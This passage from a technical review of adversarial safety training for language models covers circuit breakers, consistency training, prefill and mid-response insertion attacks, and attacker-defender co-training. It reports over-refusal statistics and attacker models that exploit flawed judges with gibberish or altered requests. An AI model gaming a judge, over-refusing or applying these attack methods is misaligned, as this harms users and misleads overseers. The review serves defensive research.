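The first term is 1 when the new activations point the same way as the old ones, 0.5 when they are 60 degrees apart, and 0 at a right angle or beyond. The second term keeps activations on the preserved texts close to their original values. Training starts with all the weight on the first term (c_s = α, c_r = 0), then gradually shifts weight to the second until both have equal weight (α/2 each).

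Both targets come from the frozen copy, so they do not move during training. The first term also stops at zero, so training pushes it no further and it needs no added cut-offs like those in CAT. Zou and colleagues also considered steering harmful activations towards a random vector of large length, but the length needed extensive tuning.

Llama 3 refuses most harmful requests, so a harmful request may never produce the activations that the method is meant to change. Zou and colleagues therefore deleted the request from the harmful examples and kept only the response. The texts on which the model's activations should stay the same included ordinary conversations, refusals and prompts from XSTest, so XSTest is less useful for measuring over-refusal afterwards.

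Circuit-breaker training cut the average ASR across ten test conditions, including plain requests, from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama-3-8B and from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral-7B. On Llama, ASR fell from 44.5% to 2.5% for GCG and from 84.9% to 3.3% for prefilling, while the MT-Bench score barely changed (8.05 to 8.00). An R2D2 version of Mistral averaged 31.7%, though it did better than the circuit-breaker version against GCG, the attack it had trained on (7.8% against 11.2%). Circuit-breaker training used none of the tested attacks.

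### Consistency training

A model that refuses a plain request but complies when someone wraps it in a role-play can already produce the right response. Consistency training uses the model's response to the plain request as the target for the wrapped request. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of this method.

Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which James Chua and colleagues had introduced earlier, works on the output. Before training, the developer samples a response y from the initial model on the clean prompt. Training then minimises

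−log π_θ(y | wrapped prompt)

This is ordinary fine-tuning for one pass through the data. Activation consistency training (ACT) works on the activations instead, and minimises the average over layers and token positions of

‖h_θ(wrapped prompt) − h₀(clean prompt)‖²

where h₀ again comes from the initial model and stays fixed.

A fixed target was not enough to make ACT stable. When Irpan and colleagues matched activations at every token position, the model's behaviour diverged. Matching only the tokens that both prompts share at the end was more stable. They also gave the loss a weight of 0.0001, because small activation gradients can change a model's behaviour a lot. Matching only the shared ending makes ACT less effective against jailbreaks that add text after the request, since the two prompts may then share only the final token.

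They tested the idea behind ACT without any training, by copying activations from a clean prompt into the processing of a wrapped one. The wrapped prompt suggested a wrong answer to an exam question, and sycophancy meant agreeing with it. Gemma 2 2B, a small model, avoided sycophancy 49% of the time by default, 65% when they copied one layer and 86% when they copied all layers.

BCT and ACT reduced sycophancy about equally in models up to Gemini 2.5 Flash, without lowering accuracy on ordinary exam questions. BCT worked better against jailbreaks. Training on answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older and weaker model, was generally worse than BCT on both sycophancy and accuracy. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of one response relative to another, was extremely effective on Gemma 2 2B but was the worst method on Gemini 2.5 Flash. DPO also pushes the model away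 from its current response to the wrapped prompt, so a good result on a small model may not carry over to a large one.

Consistency training can only spread behaviour the model already has. If the model complies with a clean prompt that makes a harmful request, its harmful response becomes the target. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites a finding by Africa and Mani that such training can worsen existing forms of misalignment. Developers therefore need to check the responses to clean prompts before using them as targets.

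### Recovering from a harmful opening

Safety training often has its main effect on the first few tokens of a response, which is why prefilling works so well. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, addressed this by training models to recover. They put the first part of a harmful response after the request and trained the model to continue with a refusal. For a request x, a harmful response h and a refusal r, the loss is

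−log π(r | x, first q tokens of h)

The openings come from a fixed dataset, so this method is also ordinary fine-tuning. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues tested it on Llama-2-7B-Chat in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025). The attack success rate fell from 23.0% to 0.8% for prefilling and from 51.0 ± 42.9% to 1.6 ± 3.6% for GCG. The GCG result is encouraging because the training contained no adversarial suffixes, but the wide spread in the initial rate makes the size of the drop uncertain.

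One explanation for the shallow effect of normal refusal training is that the loss produces little gradient on tokens the model already predicts well. If the model gives the correct next token a probability p, the slope of −log p with respect to that token's score is p − 1. At p = 0.1 the slope is −0.9, and at p = 0.99 it is −0.01. Even a model without safety training can usually continue a refusal once it has begun, so training on the later tokens changes the model little. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* proves a version of this argument for tokens whose probability is close to 1. The probabilities it measured levelled off at around 0.5, so in practice the gradient weakens but doesn't disappear. Bach and colleagues give a somewhat different account, in which early tokens get more of the gradient because they influence all the later ones.

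### The worst of 32 insertions

A model trained to recover at the start of a response may still fail in the middle. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* tests this by cutting a refusal at a random point and inserting a short piece of a harmful response there. This attack succeeded more than 75% of the time on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9b. The attacker must be able to write part of the model's reply, as in prefilling.

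The paper's defence brings back a small inner problem. For each training example, it samples 32 positions in the refusal and inserts the same harmful text at each, which gives 32 candidate states. It then scores each state τ with

Φ(τ) = (average log-probability per token of continuing the harmful text) − (the same average for the likeliest of 4 short refusals)

The score is the harmful continuation's average minus the best refusal's, so averages of −0.5 and −2.0 give a score of 1.5, and averages of −1.0 and −0.8 give −0.2. The method picks the state with the highest score and trains the model to give the refusal from that state.

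The table shows the means and standard deviations of ASRs for Llama-2-7B-Chat over three runs. The number of tokens is the length of the harmful text that the attacker supplies.

| Training | Insertion, 25 tokens | Insertion, 100 tokens | Prefilling, 25 tokens | Prefilling, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 76.6 ± 2.2% | 85.8 ± 3.0% | 75.3 ± 3.0% | 84.3 ± 2.5% |
| Recovery from harmful openings | 18.4 ± 1.0% | 34.3 ± 0.4% | 3.8 ± 1.1% | 20.9 ± 2.2% |
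| Worst of 32 insertions | 2.7 ± 0.3% | 5.9 ± 0.4% | 6.5 ± 1.8% | 21.2 ± 2.3% |

The new method did far better against insertions and about the same against prefilling. Results on other models were mixed. On Llama-3.1-8B, it did better than recovery training against long prefills (23.1% versus 29.0% at 100 tokens), but on Gemma-2-9b it did worse at every prefill length (29.2% versus 22.6% at 100 tokens).

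GCG's attack success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat fell from 34.5% to 2.5%, but the 34.5% is for the model before this training, so ordinary refusal training or simple recovery training might explain part of the fall. The main experiments also don't include a version that trains on one of the 32 states chosen at random, so the gain over recovery training could come from varying the position instead of choosing the worst state.

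### Why choosing from a list is steadier than optimising

A gradient search can overshoot, stall or drift to activations that no prompt produces. Choosing the worst of 32 candidates needs no step size or stopping rule, and the result is always text that the model can process normally. If the scoring is poor, the method trains on a less damaging but still valid example.

The difficulty of the chosen examples also varies less. Suppose the candidates' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A single random candidate scores 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.29. The highest score among 32 candidates is 0.97 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.03, so the batches are about equally hard.

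Choosing the worst candidate can still make the gradient jump. In the example with one weight and two attacks, the slope jumped between −1 and +1. If each update instead draws two attacks at random, allowing repeats, and trains on the worse draw, it trains on the worse attack three-quarters of the time and on the other a quarter of the time. The average slope then jumps only between −0.5 and +0.5. Drawing more candidates brings the choice closer to the true worst case but makes the jump larger.

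These are reasons to expect steadier training, and the small standard deviations in the table are consistent with that. However, *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* does not compare its selection with an optimised search for the same states, and the spread for ordinary refusal training was also at most about 3 points.

### Selecting prompts by the model's own failures

Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, changed which prompts the model trained on without altering the prompts themselves. They took 5,000 jailbreak prompts from the public WildJailbreak collection and sampled 64 responses to each from the model they wanted to train. They defined a prompt's hardness as the share of its responses that at least two of three automated judges labeled harmful.

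Llama-3-8B never responded harmfully to 2,607 of the prompts, always responded harmfully to 5, and sometimes did so to the other 2,388. Gupta and colleagues paired each of these 2,388 prompts with one of the model's own safe responses and trained on the hardest half. They sampled 320,000 responses, more than Akhondzadeh and colleagues' attack searches evaluate in one training iteration, but they only had to do this once. The scores describe the model before training, so a prompt may no longer be hard by the time the model trains on it.

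The next table gives the ASR on WildJailbreak's test prompts and the share of harmless prompts that each model refused. These harmless prompts have the form of a jailbreak, such as a long role-play, but ask for nothing harmful. The mixed versions alternate jailbreak prompts with harmless prompts of this kind, each paired with a helpful response.

| Training data | Llama-3-8B, ASR | Llama-3-8B, refusal | Llama-3.2-3B, ASR | Llama-3.2-3B, refusal |
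|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 11.5% | 22.4% | 20.1% | 14.3% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 1.1% | 90.0% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6% | 0.9% | 91.4% |
| Hardest half, mixed | 5.1% | 49.0% | 3.4% | 66.2% |
| Random half, mixed | 7.9% | 30.0% | 6.8% | 52.4% |

With a second set of harmless prompts included, training only on jailbreaks raised refusal to 74–94%. Refusal of plain harmless prompts also rose, from about 5% to 32–55%. Fine-tuning on the same number of plain harmless prompts had much smaller effects, so the jailbreak data caused most of the over-refusal. The models seem to have learned to refuse anything in the form of a jailbreak, a shortcut that may also explain R2D2's refusals.

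Mixing lowered refusal rates on the two jailbreak-like sets to 30–51% for the larger model and 52–72% for the smaller one, but raised the ASR on WildJailbreak by 2 to 6 percentage points. Gupta and colleagues say that the mixed versions had much lower ASRs than the original models on all three safety tests, but their results for the larger model on WildGuardMix contradict this. The original model's ASR was 3.2%, compared with 2.9% after mixed training on the hardest half and 4.4% after mixed training on a random half.

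Choosing the hardest prompts had less effect than the title might suggest. Without mixing, training on the hardest half gave nearly the same ASR as training on a random half. With mixing, the hardest half gave a lower ASR but much more over-refusal, so choosing harder prompts mainly traded one for the other. Gupta and colleagues list a single seed, tested only Llama models, and used stored test prompts rather than adaptive ones.

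The order of the data may also matter. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training on preference data in stages suppressed unsafe responses about three times as strongly as standard DPO. The effect extended well beyond the opening of the response. Between tokens 20 and 100, average suppression was 9.0, compared with 3.3 for standard DPO.

### What a fixed signal misses

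Stable training can still leave a model open to attacks that the training signal didn't represent, and these gaps tend to depend on what each method fixed in advance. Some successful GCG prompts got the ReFAT version of Llama to answer in Italian or in slang. Yu and colleagues noted that these contexts are very different from the harmless instructions they had used to compute the refusal direction, and recommended a more diverse set. Training a model on harmful openings left it much more vulnerable to harmful text inserted later.

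Some resistance does carry over to attacks that were not used in training, so the gaps are narrower than this might suggest. ReFAT roughly halved GCG's success on Llama without training on any GCG prompts, and circuit breakers worked against ten kinds of test that were absent from their training. But these tests cover only the attacks and settings that the developers chose.

Circuit breakers show how much those settings can matter. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn (2024) made a few simple changes to an embedding attack and broke the circuit-breaker models on 100% of attempts. Zou and colleagues had reported success rates of 9.6% and 15.7% for attacks of this type. A weak attack had made the defence look stronger than it was, as with gradient masking in image classifiers.

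The original paper partly answers this criticism by calling attacks on the embeddings "an unrealistically strong threat model". Schwinn accepts that the finding may not apply directly to prompt attacks. Still, Zou and colleagues had presented resistance to embedding attacks as evidence of worst-case robustness, and that evidence no longer holds. *The Attacker Moves Second* later got past circuit breakers with other adaptive attacks, so the weakness is not limited to embedding attacks.

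Both results show that a developer who removes the search from training still needs it for testing, not that fixed targets are a bad way to train. A search that fails during testing wastes computation and may give false reassurance, but it does not disturb the model's weights. If developers then revise the signal to cover the failures they find and train again, they are again alternating between the inner and outer problems, but much more slowly.

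## From 2025: how training an attacker alongside the model goes wrong

Co-training aims to avoid both the blind spots of a fixed training signal and the slowness of a search such as GCG. It uses a language model as the attacker and updates it in the same training process as the defender. Once trained, the attacker can write a readable attack without a search. But each model learns from data the other produces, so every update to one changes the problem the other has to solve.

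Co-training usually uses reinforcement learning (RL). The attacker writes prompts, the defender answers them, and a judge assigns each side a reward for each exchange. Training then makes outputs with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

### Self-RedTeam: one model in both roles

Self-RedTeam, first released in June 2025, uses one set of weights for both the attacker and the defender and changes only the instructions. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*. As the attacker, the model receives a seed request from a pool of 26,000, half of them harmful. It rewrites a harmful seed to hide its purpose, and a harmless seed to look suspicious while staying harmless. As the defender, it answers the rewritten prompt. The harmless seeds keep the defender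 from winning by refusing everything. The model reasons in both roles, and its reasoning in each role is hidden from the other.

A judge model, WildGuard, labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful and whether the response is a refusal. If each part of the reward is worth one point, the defender gets:

- +1 for a harmless response and −1 for a harmful one
- +1 for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one, and −1 for doing the opposite

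The attacker's reward is the negative of the total, plus a reward for preserving the seed's harmful or harmless intent. Both roles also earn a reward for following the output format.

Liu and colleagues support the design with an argument about the game's equilibrium, the point where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. Suppose a plain refusal always scores zero. The defender could refuse everything, so its score at equilibrium cannot be below zero. If any prompt led to a score below zero, the attacker would switch to it, so no such prompt exists at equilibrium. The reward model therefore scores every response there as safe. This does not show that training reaches the equilibrium, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that doing so exactly is hard in practice.

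When the attacker and defender share weights, each update pushes the same weights towards opposite goals. Liu and colleagues found it critical to normalise the rewards separately for each role. If the attacker averages +0.5 and the defender −0.5, the joint average is 0. An attack that earns 0.3 is worse than the attacker's average but better than the joint average, so training with joint normalisation would reinforce it.

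### Does an evolving attacker help?

To find out, Liu and colleagues also trained the defender alone, by RL against a static set of attacks. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The first four rows are ASRs on stored adversarial prompts, and the last is the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of conversational quality. "With fine-tuning" means they mixed in ordinary fine-tuning on the original model's own answers.

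| Test | Original | Static attacks | Self-play | Static attacks, with fine-tuning | Self-play, with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 74.2% | 51.4% | 27.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| WildGuardTest | 16.9% | 9.4% | 5.4% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| HarmBench | 13.1% | 8.3% | 4.6% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| DAN (human-written jailbreaks) | 21.7% | 12.2% | 4.0% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate | 36.9% | 22.5% | 21.0% | 35.5% | 38.1% |

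Without the extra fine-tuning, training against the evolving attacker cut attack success rates by roughly half or more compared with training against the static one, but both made the model much worse at conversation. Fine-tuning restored conversational quality but reversed part of the safety gain. On DAN, it removed the advantage over training against static attacks.

Some of the difference may come from the amount of data. Self-play without fine-tuning used about 50% more training samples than static attacks and took 44–48% longer. With fine-tuning, the two methods took almost the same time on a Llama model (3 hours 32 minutes for self-play and 3 hours 35 minutes for static attacks). That comparison is fairer, and self-play still did better on three of the four tests.

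From the training curves alone, the defender trained on static attacks would have looked better than the self-play defender. It quickly became almost perfectly harmless on those attacks, while the self-play defender started badly and improved gradually. Newly generated attacks succeeded against the self-play defender more often than most of the stored ones did. On the same Qwen model, with fine-tuning, PAIR's attack success rate fell from 21.8% to 10.8%, but the rate for X-Teaming, which spreads an attack over several turns of conversation, fell only from 76% to 66%.

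### A game that never settles

Two learners that each follow their own gradient can circle a solution without reaching it. The simplest example is the game

min over x, max over y of xy

in which the defender controls x, the attacker controls y, and the attacker's payoff is xy. Suppose a positive y means that the attacker favours role-play and a negative y that it favours disguised coding tasks. A negative x means that the defender guards mainly against role-play, and a positive x that it guards mainly against coding tasks. The attacker gains whenever the defender is guarding against the wrong thing. At x = 0 and y = 0, neither side can gain by moving.

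If both sides take a gradient step of size η at the same time, x becomes x − ηy and y becomes y + ηx. The squared distance from the equilibrium is then

(x − ηy)² + (y + ηx)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²)

With η = 0.1, each step multiplies the distance by √1.01, or about 1.005. After 100 steps the players have circled the equilibrium about one and a half times and are 1.64 times as far from it as when they started.

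A smaller step slows the spiral but doesn't stop it, whereas in the earlier example with one weight and two attacks, it brought the weight closer to the minimum. With η = 0.01, covering the same angle takes 1,000 steps, and the distance grows by 5%. If the players take turns, each responding to the other's latest move, the path stays bounded but keeps circling.

The cycle depends on a trade-off in which guarding against one attack leaves the defender open to the other. A large language model may be able to learn to resist both, which would remove the cause of the cycle. The xy game therefore shows that cycling is possible, but testing whether it happens in large language models requires training runs.

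Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also trained one model in both roles in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*. A judge scores each response from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The attacker's reward is (score − 1)/4, and the defender's is (5 − score)/4. When the system stored no past failures, the two reward curves looked much like the game, swinging back and forth around 0.5 as near-perfect mirror images with no upward trend.

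The two rewards add up to 1 by construction, so the mirroring is not evidence of anything. A score of 4, for example, gives 0.75 to the attacker and 0.25 to the defender. Only the size of the swings and the lack of a trend are informative, and a flat average could also mean that both sides were improving at the same pace. Wang and colleagues think the model kept overfitting to its current opponent and forgetting earlier ones, but the curves are not a test of this.

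The swings seem to have done limited damage. On Qwen2.5-7B, GCG attacks succeeded 85.2% of the time with no defence, 4.7% after self-play without stored failures, and 1.7% after self-play with an experience pool that replays them. The rate was 5.8% when the attacker and defender were separate models, so sharing weights did not make this system worse.

### When every attack fails

Many co-training systems use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an RL algorithm that compares several outputs for the same input. For a group of attacks on one request, attack i gets the advantage

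A_i = (r_i − r̄) / σ

where r_i is its reward, r̄ is the group's average and σ is the group's standard deviation. A positive advantage makes an attack more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. If every attack in the group gets the same reward, every advantage is zero.

If an attack succeeds 2% of the time and the attacker samples attacks in groups of 8, the chance that all 8 fail is 0.98⁸, or about 85%. Groups with no successes give no information about which attacks work. Most of the other groups contain a single success, whose advantage is √7, or about 2.6, while each failure gets about −0.4. The attacker therefore learns mainly from a few lucky prompts, each of which has a large effect on its training. Doubling the group size to 16 still leaves about 72% of groups without a success.

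A success rate of 2% is realistic once a defender has improved. In *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a co-training method that rewards variety and replays old attacks, attackers succeeded against the defender from the same round only 1.56–3.44% of the time. The defender can lose its training signal for the same reason, because GRPO cannot rank its sampled answers to an attack if they are all safe.

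Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, recorded how often this happens. A Qwen2.5-14B attacker wrote a group of 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests, and was rewarded only when an attack succeeded against the current defender, the smaller Phi-4-mini. Early on, about 4% of attacks succeeded and 39% of groups carried a signal. Successes were probably concentrated on the easier requests, since an even spread would have put at least one success in about half the groups. By the end, 40% of attacks succeeded and 89% of groups carried a signal. Sparse reward was only an early problem here, because the attacker improved faster than the defender.

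### Why rewards narrow an attacker

An attacker can also succeed so reliably with one strategy that it stops using others, a failure called mode collapse. It can happen even if the optimisation works perfectly. RL systems often add a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from a reference model. In *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025), the best possible attacker under such a penalty writes prompt x with a probability proportional to

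p_ref(x) · exp(r(x)/β)

where p_ref(x) is the reference model's probability of writing x and r(x) is the expected reward. Suppose one attack succeeds 90% of the time and another 80%. With β = 0.02, the better attack gains on the other by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. An attacker that started out using both equally would almost never use the second, although a defender needs to resist it too.

Yun and colleagues began with attackers trained against a fixed victim model, including generative flow networks (GFlowNets). GFlowNets aim to sample many high-reward prompts in proportion to a target instead of finding the single best one. The attackers still kept repeating a few easy attacks that worked. Three sample prompts from the GFlowNet attacker are all requests for a person's home address or location.

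Their own method periodically trains the victim to refuse the attacks found so far, so repeating them no longer earns the attacker a reward. It then resets the attacker to its original weights. The resulting attacks succeeded 31.28% of the time against a model hardened with GFlowNet attacks, while GFlowNet attacks succeeded 0.07% of the time against a model hardened with the new attacks. The change added 6% to the computation.

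Self-RedTeam gives similar evidence. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic, out of 35 in their classification. In self-play, no tactic exceeded 30%. However, self-play attackers that did not reason before writing produced the least varied attacks, so a changing defender is not enough to ensure variety.

### Three runs that narrowed while succeeding

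The attacks from Tava's attacker did become less varied during co-training. Each run had 12 rounds, with two attacker updates and then one defender update per round. To measure variety, Tava collected eight attacks on each of 26 requests, turned them into vectors, and averaged the cosine distance between attacks on the same request. Attack diversity retention is this average divided by the untrained attacker's average, so a ratio of 1 means the attacks are as varied as they were before training.

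At the end, the three runs had ratios of 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63. The share of requests on which the first attack succeeded against the original defender had risen from 4% to 85% in the first run, from 0% to 58% in the second and from 0% to 77% in the third. The ratio did not decline steadily. It reached 1.41 after the first update in one run and 1.66 after the second update in another, so an early check would have shown attacks becoming more varied.

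Part of the drop comes from length, because longer texts tend to have more similar vectors and the attacks grew longer. Comparing only attacks of similar length gives ratios of 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72. The strategies also shifted toward presenting the request as fiction or a hypothetical, which accounted for 14% of successes in the first three updates and 63% in the last three. By the final update its share was 79%, 63% and 32% in the three runs, so the runs lost similar amounts of variety but ended with different mixes of attacks.

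Before training, Tava had also fixed a rule for stopping a degenerate run. A run would stop if any of these conditions held:

- more than 20% of attacks were invalid in each of the last three update attempts
- the share of requests broken within eight attacks had once reached 50% but was at most 10% at each of the last four checks
- the last six attempts all had too little signal for an update

No run met any of them. The rule detects an attacker that has stopped working, and these attackers worked better than ever.

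The experiment had no version with a fixed defender, so it does not show that co-training caused the narrowing. Tava also chose the stopping point after seeing that all three runs had recently fallen below the 0.75 threshold, which makes the confidence intervals too optimistic. The experiment does reproduce, with different models, an effect that Blake Bullwinkel and colleagues had reported earlier.

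### What a narrow attacker teaches the defender

A defender trained on a narrow range of attacks may learn to resist only those. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* tested this by training an RL attacker against a Qwen3-4B agent, then adding the attacker's successful attacks to the defender's training data. The attacker finished training before the defender started, so this was not co-training, but it isolates the effect of the data.

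The attacks concentrated on two templates. After the defender was trained on them, the attack success rate for stored attacks of unfamiliar types fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, but for one of those types it rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. The training still helped against a new adversary that used a genetic search to adapt to the trained defender. This adversary succeeded in 40.0% of cases, compared with 57.5% against the undefended agent, although with only 40 test cases the difference is seven successes. The training also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 61.9% to 49.5%.

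Later attacks also made slightly worse training data. The researchers trained a new defender on the attacker's output from each phase. An unfamiliar attack succeeded 20.0% of the time against the defender trained on the first phase and 25.0% of the time against the one trained on the fifth.

### Defining collapse and forgetting

Yu and colleagues give formal definitions of mode collapse, which they call strategy collapse, and of forgetting. They sort attacks into a grid of 120 cells, made up of 12 categories of harm and 10 styles of attack. If p is the distribution of attacks over the cells, its entropy is H(p) = −Σ p log p. This is 0 when all attacks fall in one cell and log 120, about 4.79, when they spread evenly. An attacker has collapsed if

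H(p) / log 120 < τ

for a chosen threshold τ between 0 and 1, with most of the probability in a few dominant cells. An attacker that used ten cells equally would score 2.30/4.79, or 0.48.

Yu and colleagues compared DACE with MAGIC, an earlier co-training method. Over the last 15 steps of training, MAGIC's attacks fell in 55 of the 120 cells and DACE's in 106. Their entropies were much closer, at 3.382 and 3.457, which give scores of 0.71 and 0.72. Almost any threshold would therefore classify the two attackers the same way under the formal definition of collapse, even though the cell counts suggest that MAGIC's collapsed. DACE's additional cells must contain few attacks. The strategy labels also come from different sources, because DACE's attacker labels its own strategy, while the researchers labeled MAGIC's attacks afterwards.

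MAGIC's attacker deteriorated in a way that the entropy does not measure. The next table shows both attackers' average ASRs against four models that neither had trained against.

| Attacker | MAGIC | DACE |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.5% | 33.5% |
| Step 150 | 43.9% | 63.5% |
| Step 300 | 14.3% | 67.7% |

By step 300, MAGIC's attacker was weaker than an untrained model against all four. Its ASR against MAGIC's own defender had also fallen, from 7.7% to 3.8%, so specialising in that opponent does not explain the decline. The cause may be a lack of reward, because the defender was by then blocking nearly everything. Tava's attackers failed differently, becoming narrower as they grew stronger.

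For forgetting, Yu and colleagues take the attacks that succeeded against the defender at an earlier time t₀ and replay them at a later time t:

F(t₀, t) = average of [ASR at t − ASR at t₀]

If F exceeds a chosen tolerance, the defender has forgotten. For example, if the old attacks used to work 60% of the time and now work 75% of the time, F is 15 percentage points.

This definition misses a common kind of forgetting. Suppose a set of attacks works 80% of the time when the attacker finds it. The defender trains on the attacks until they work 5% of the time, then moves on to newer ones, and the old attacks recover to 50%. The defender has lost most of the resistance it had learned, but F is −30 points because it compares the current 50% with the original 80%. Comparing the current ASR with the lowest ASR since t₀ would give a loss of 45 points.

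When Yu and colleagues replayed attackers from earlier rounds against later DACE defenders, no combination had an ASR above 1.88%, which rules out serious forgetting in DACE by either measure. But their main experiments measure forgetting only in DACE itself, so they don't show that the defender would have forgotten without replay. Wang and colleagues compared training with and without an experience pool and found a benefit from replay, but that benefit may not come from preventing forgetting. The measured evidence for attacker collapse is therefore much stronger than that for defender forgetting.

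### When the judge is wrong

The attacker and defender both learn from the judge's verdicts, and the judge's mistakes matter more as the defender improves. Suppose a judge recognises every successful attack but also marks 2% of failed attacks as successes. When half of all attacks work, about 2% of the attacks rewarded are failures, but when only 1% work, about 66% are. The attacker then learns mostly to produce failed attacks that the judge marks as successes, while the defender loses reward for safe answers.

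Gibberish can benefit the attacker even without a false report of harm. Suppose each part of Self-RedTeam's reward is worth one point. The attacker writes a garbled prompt that the judge labels harmful, and the defender replies that it does not understand. If the judge counts this reply as harmless but not as a refusal, the defender gets 1 − 1 = 0 and so does the attacker. A well-written attack that the defender refuses would have given the attacker −2. Yun and colleagues penalize moving away from the reference model partly to keep prompts natural and comprehensible. Tava's validity check might miss gibberish because it tests only an attack's length and whether it opens with a stock refusal.

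An attacker can also change the intent of the seed request it is given to rewrite. It gets −2 if it leaves a harmless seed harmless and the defender answers, but +2 if it makes the seed harmful and the defender complies, which could outweigh the penalty for changing the intent. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, the share of rewrites that kept the seed's intent fell to about 60%, so some of the attacker's high success rate came from rewrites that no longer made the original request.

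The type of judge affects how often an attacker exploits flaws in it. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) trained attackers against fixed models at NVIDIA for *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*. In early experiments, they trained an attacker for a single goal and took the reward directly from an automated detector. Such detectors often look for set patterns in a response. The attacks were simpler, and the attacker more often exploited flaws in the detector. When they used many goals and a language model that judged attacks by written criteria specific to each goal, they found no significant exploitation.

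Altered requests were still a problem. For some unfamiliar goals, the process that prepared the attacker's instructions changed the goal so much that the detector was testing for something else, and the measured success rate was zero.

Judge error does not fully account for the gains from co-training. Liu and colleagues trained a second version of Self-RedTeam with a judge from another family, Qwen3Guard, and it did better than the first on 8 of 11 safety measures, including tests that WildGuard scored. If the model had mainly learned to exploit its training judge's errors, switching judges should have exposed this. But final scores do not show how much the judge's mistakes disturbed training. Tava also notes that the shift towards fictional and hypothetical framing could partly reflect what the judge tends to mark as a success.

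### A bonus for variety that caused collapse

An obvious response to mode collapse is to reward variety. Padmakumar and colleagues had some reason to try this, because the best of their trained attackers produced slightly less varied successful attacks than the original model did. But across their trained attackers, the more successful ones also tended to be more varied, the reverse of the pattern within Tava's runs.

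When Padmakumar and colleagues added a diversity term to the attacker's reward, it sometimes produced an attacker that was both more varied and more successful on unfamiliar goals. But it also made learning less stable, and some runs collapsed, leaving very poor attackers. The researchers trained only the attacker, so the diversity term can cause this instability even when the defender doesn't change.

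Sparse reward suggests one way it could happen, since they also used GRPO. Suppose the reward is 1 for success plus λd, where d measures how unusual an attack is. In a group with no success, the rewards differ only in λd, and the advantage is

(λd_i − λd̄) / (λσ_d) = (d_i − d̄) / σ_d

In a group with no successful attacks, the weight λ cancels out, so the bonus fully determines the update however small the developer makes λ. At a 2% success rate with groups of 8, about 85% of groups contain no success. Most updates would then teach the attacker to write unusual prompts whether or not they work. Lowering λ would help only in groups that contain a success.

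## 2025–2026: methods that steady attacker and defender training

### Damping the xy game

In the xy game, each player's step depends only on the other player's position, so nothing pulls either of them back towards the equilibrium. A penalty can supply that pull. Suppose each player pays half the square of its own distance from zero. The game becomes

min over x, max over y of xy + x²/2 − y²/2

If both sides take a step of size η at the same time, x becomes (1 − η)x − ηy and y becomes (1 − η)y + ηx. Each step multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by (1 − η)² + η². With η = 0.1 this is 0.82, so the distance itself is multiplied by √0.82, or about 0.906. After 100 steps the players are at about 0.005% of their original distance. Without the penalty, the factor per step was about 1.005.

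The penalty has to be strong enough for the step size. With penalty strength λ and step size η, each step multiplies the squared distance by (1 − ηλ)² + η². At η = 0.1, the players spiral outwards unless λ is above about 0.05. A smaller step size lowers this threshold, so it can stop the spiral once there is a penalty, whereas in the original game it only slowed the spiral.

A penalty can also move the point where the game settles. If the penalty measures the defender's distance from x = 1 instead of x = 0, the players settle at x = 0.5 and y = 0.5. In safety training, the penalty usually measures distance from the model as it was before training, including its flaws, so training with a very strong penalty may progress steadily towards a weak defence.

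### AdvGame's unique equilibrium

AdvGame, which Paulus and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, applies a penalty of this kind to a separate attacker and defender that train at the same time. The attacker rewrites a seed request s as an attack x, and the defender gives a response y. They maximise the averages of

attacker: R_att − β log[ρ(x | s) / ρ_ref(x | s)]

defender: R_def − β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

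where ρ and π are the probabilities that the two models assign to their outputs, and ρ_ref and π_ref are the probabilities from the models before training. Averaged over outputs, each log ratio is a KL divergence. The weight β is 0.1. As in Yun and colleagues' method, the penalty also keeps the attacks readable.

Paulus and colleagues prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium in the tabular case, where each player can set the probability of every output separately. The defender's best answer to one prompt then has no effect on how it answers any other, and the penalty makes that best answer unique. The attacker also has a single best strategy against this defender. The players have no incentive to cycle, because the defender's best answers do not depend on which attacks it receives.

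A neural network uses the same weights for every prompt, so learning to resist role-play can change how it handles disguised coding tasks. This trade-off drives the cycle in the xy game, but the tabular case assumes it does not exist. The defender in the proof also knows the original seed and whether it is harmful, while a real defender sees only the rewritten prompt and has to infer the rest. The proof therefore gives a reason to expect steadier training but does not guarantee that two neural networks will reach the equilibrium.

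### Rewards that do not pay for gibberish

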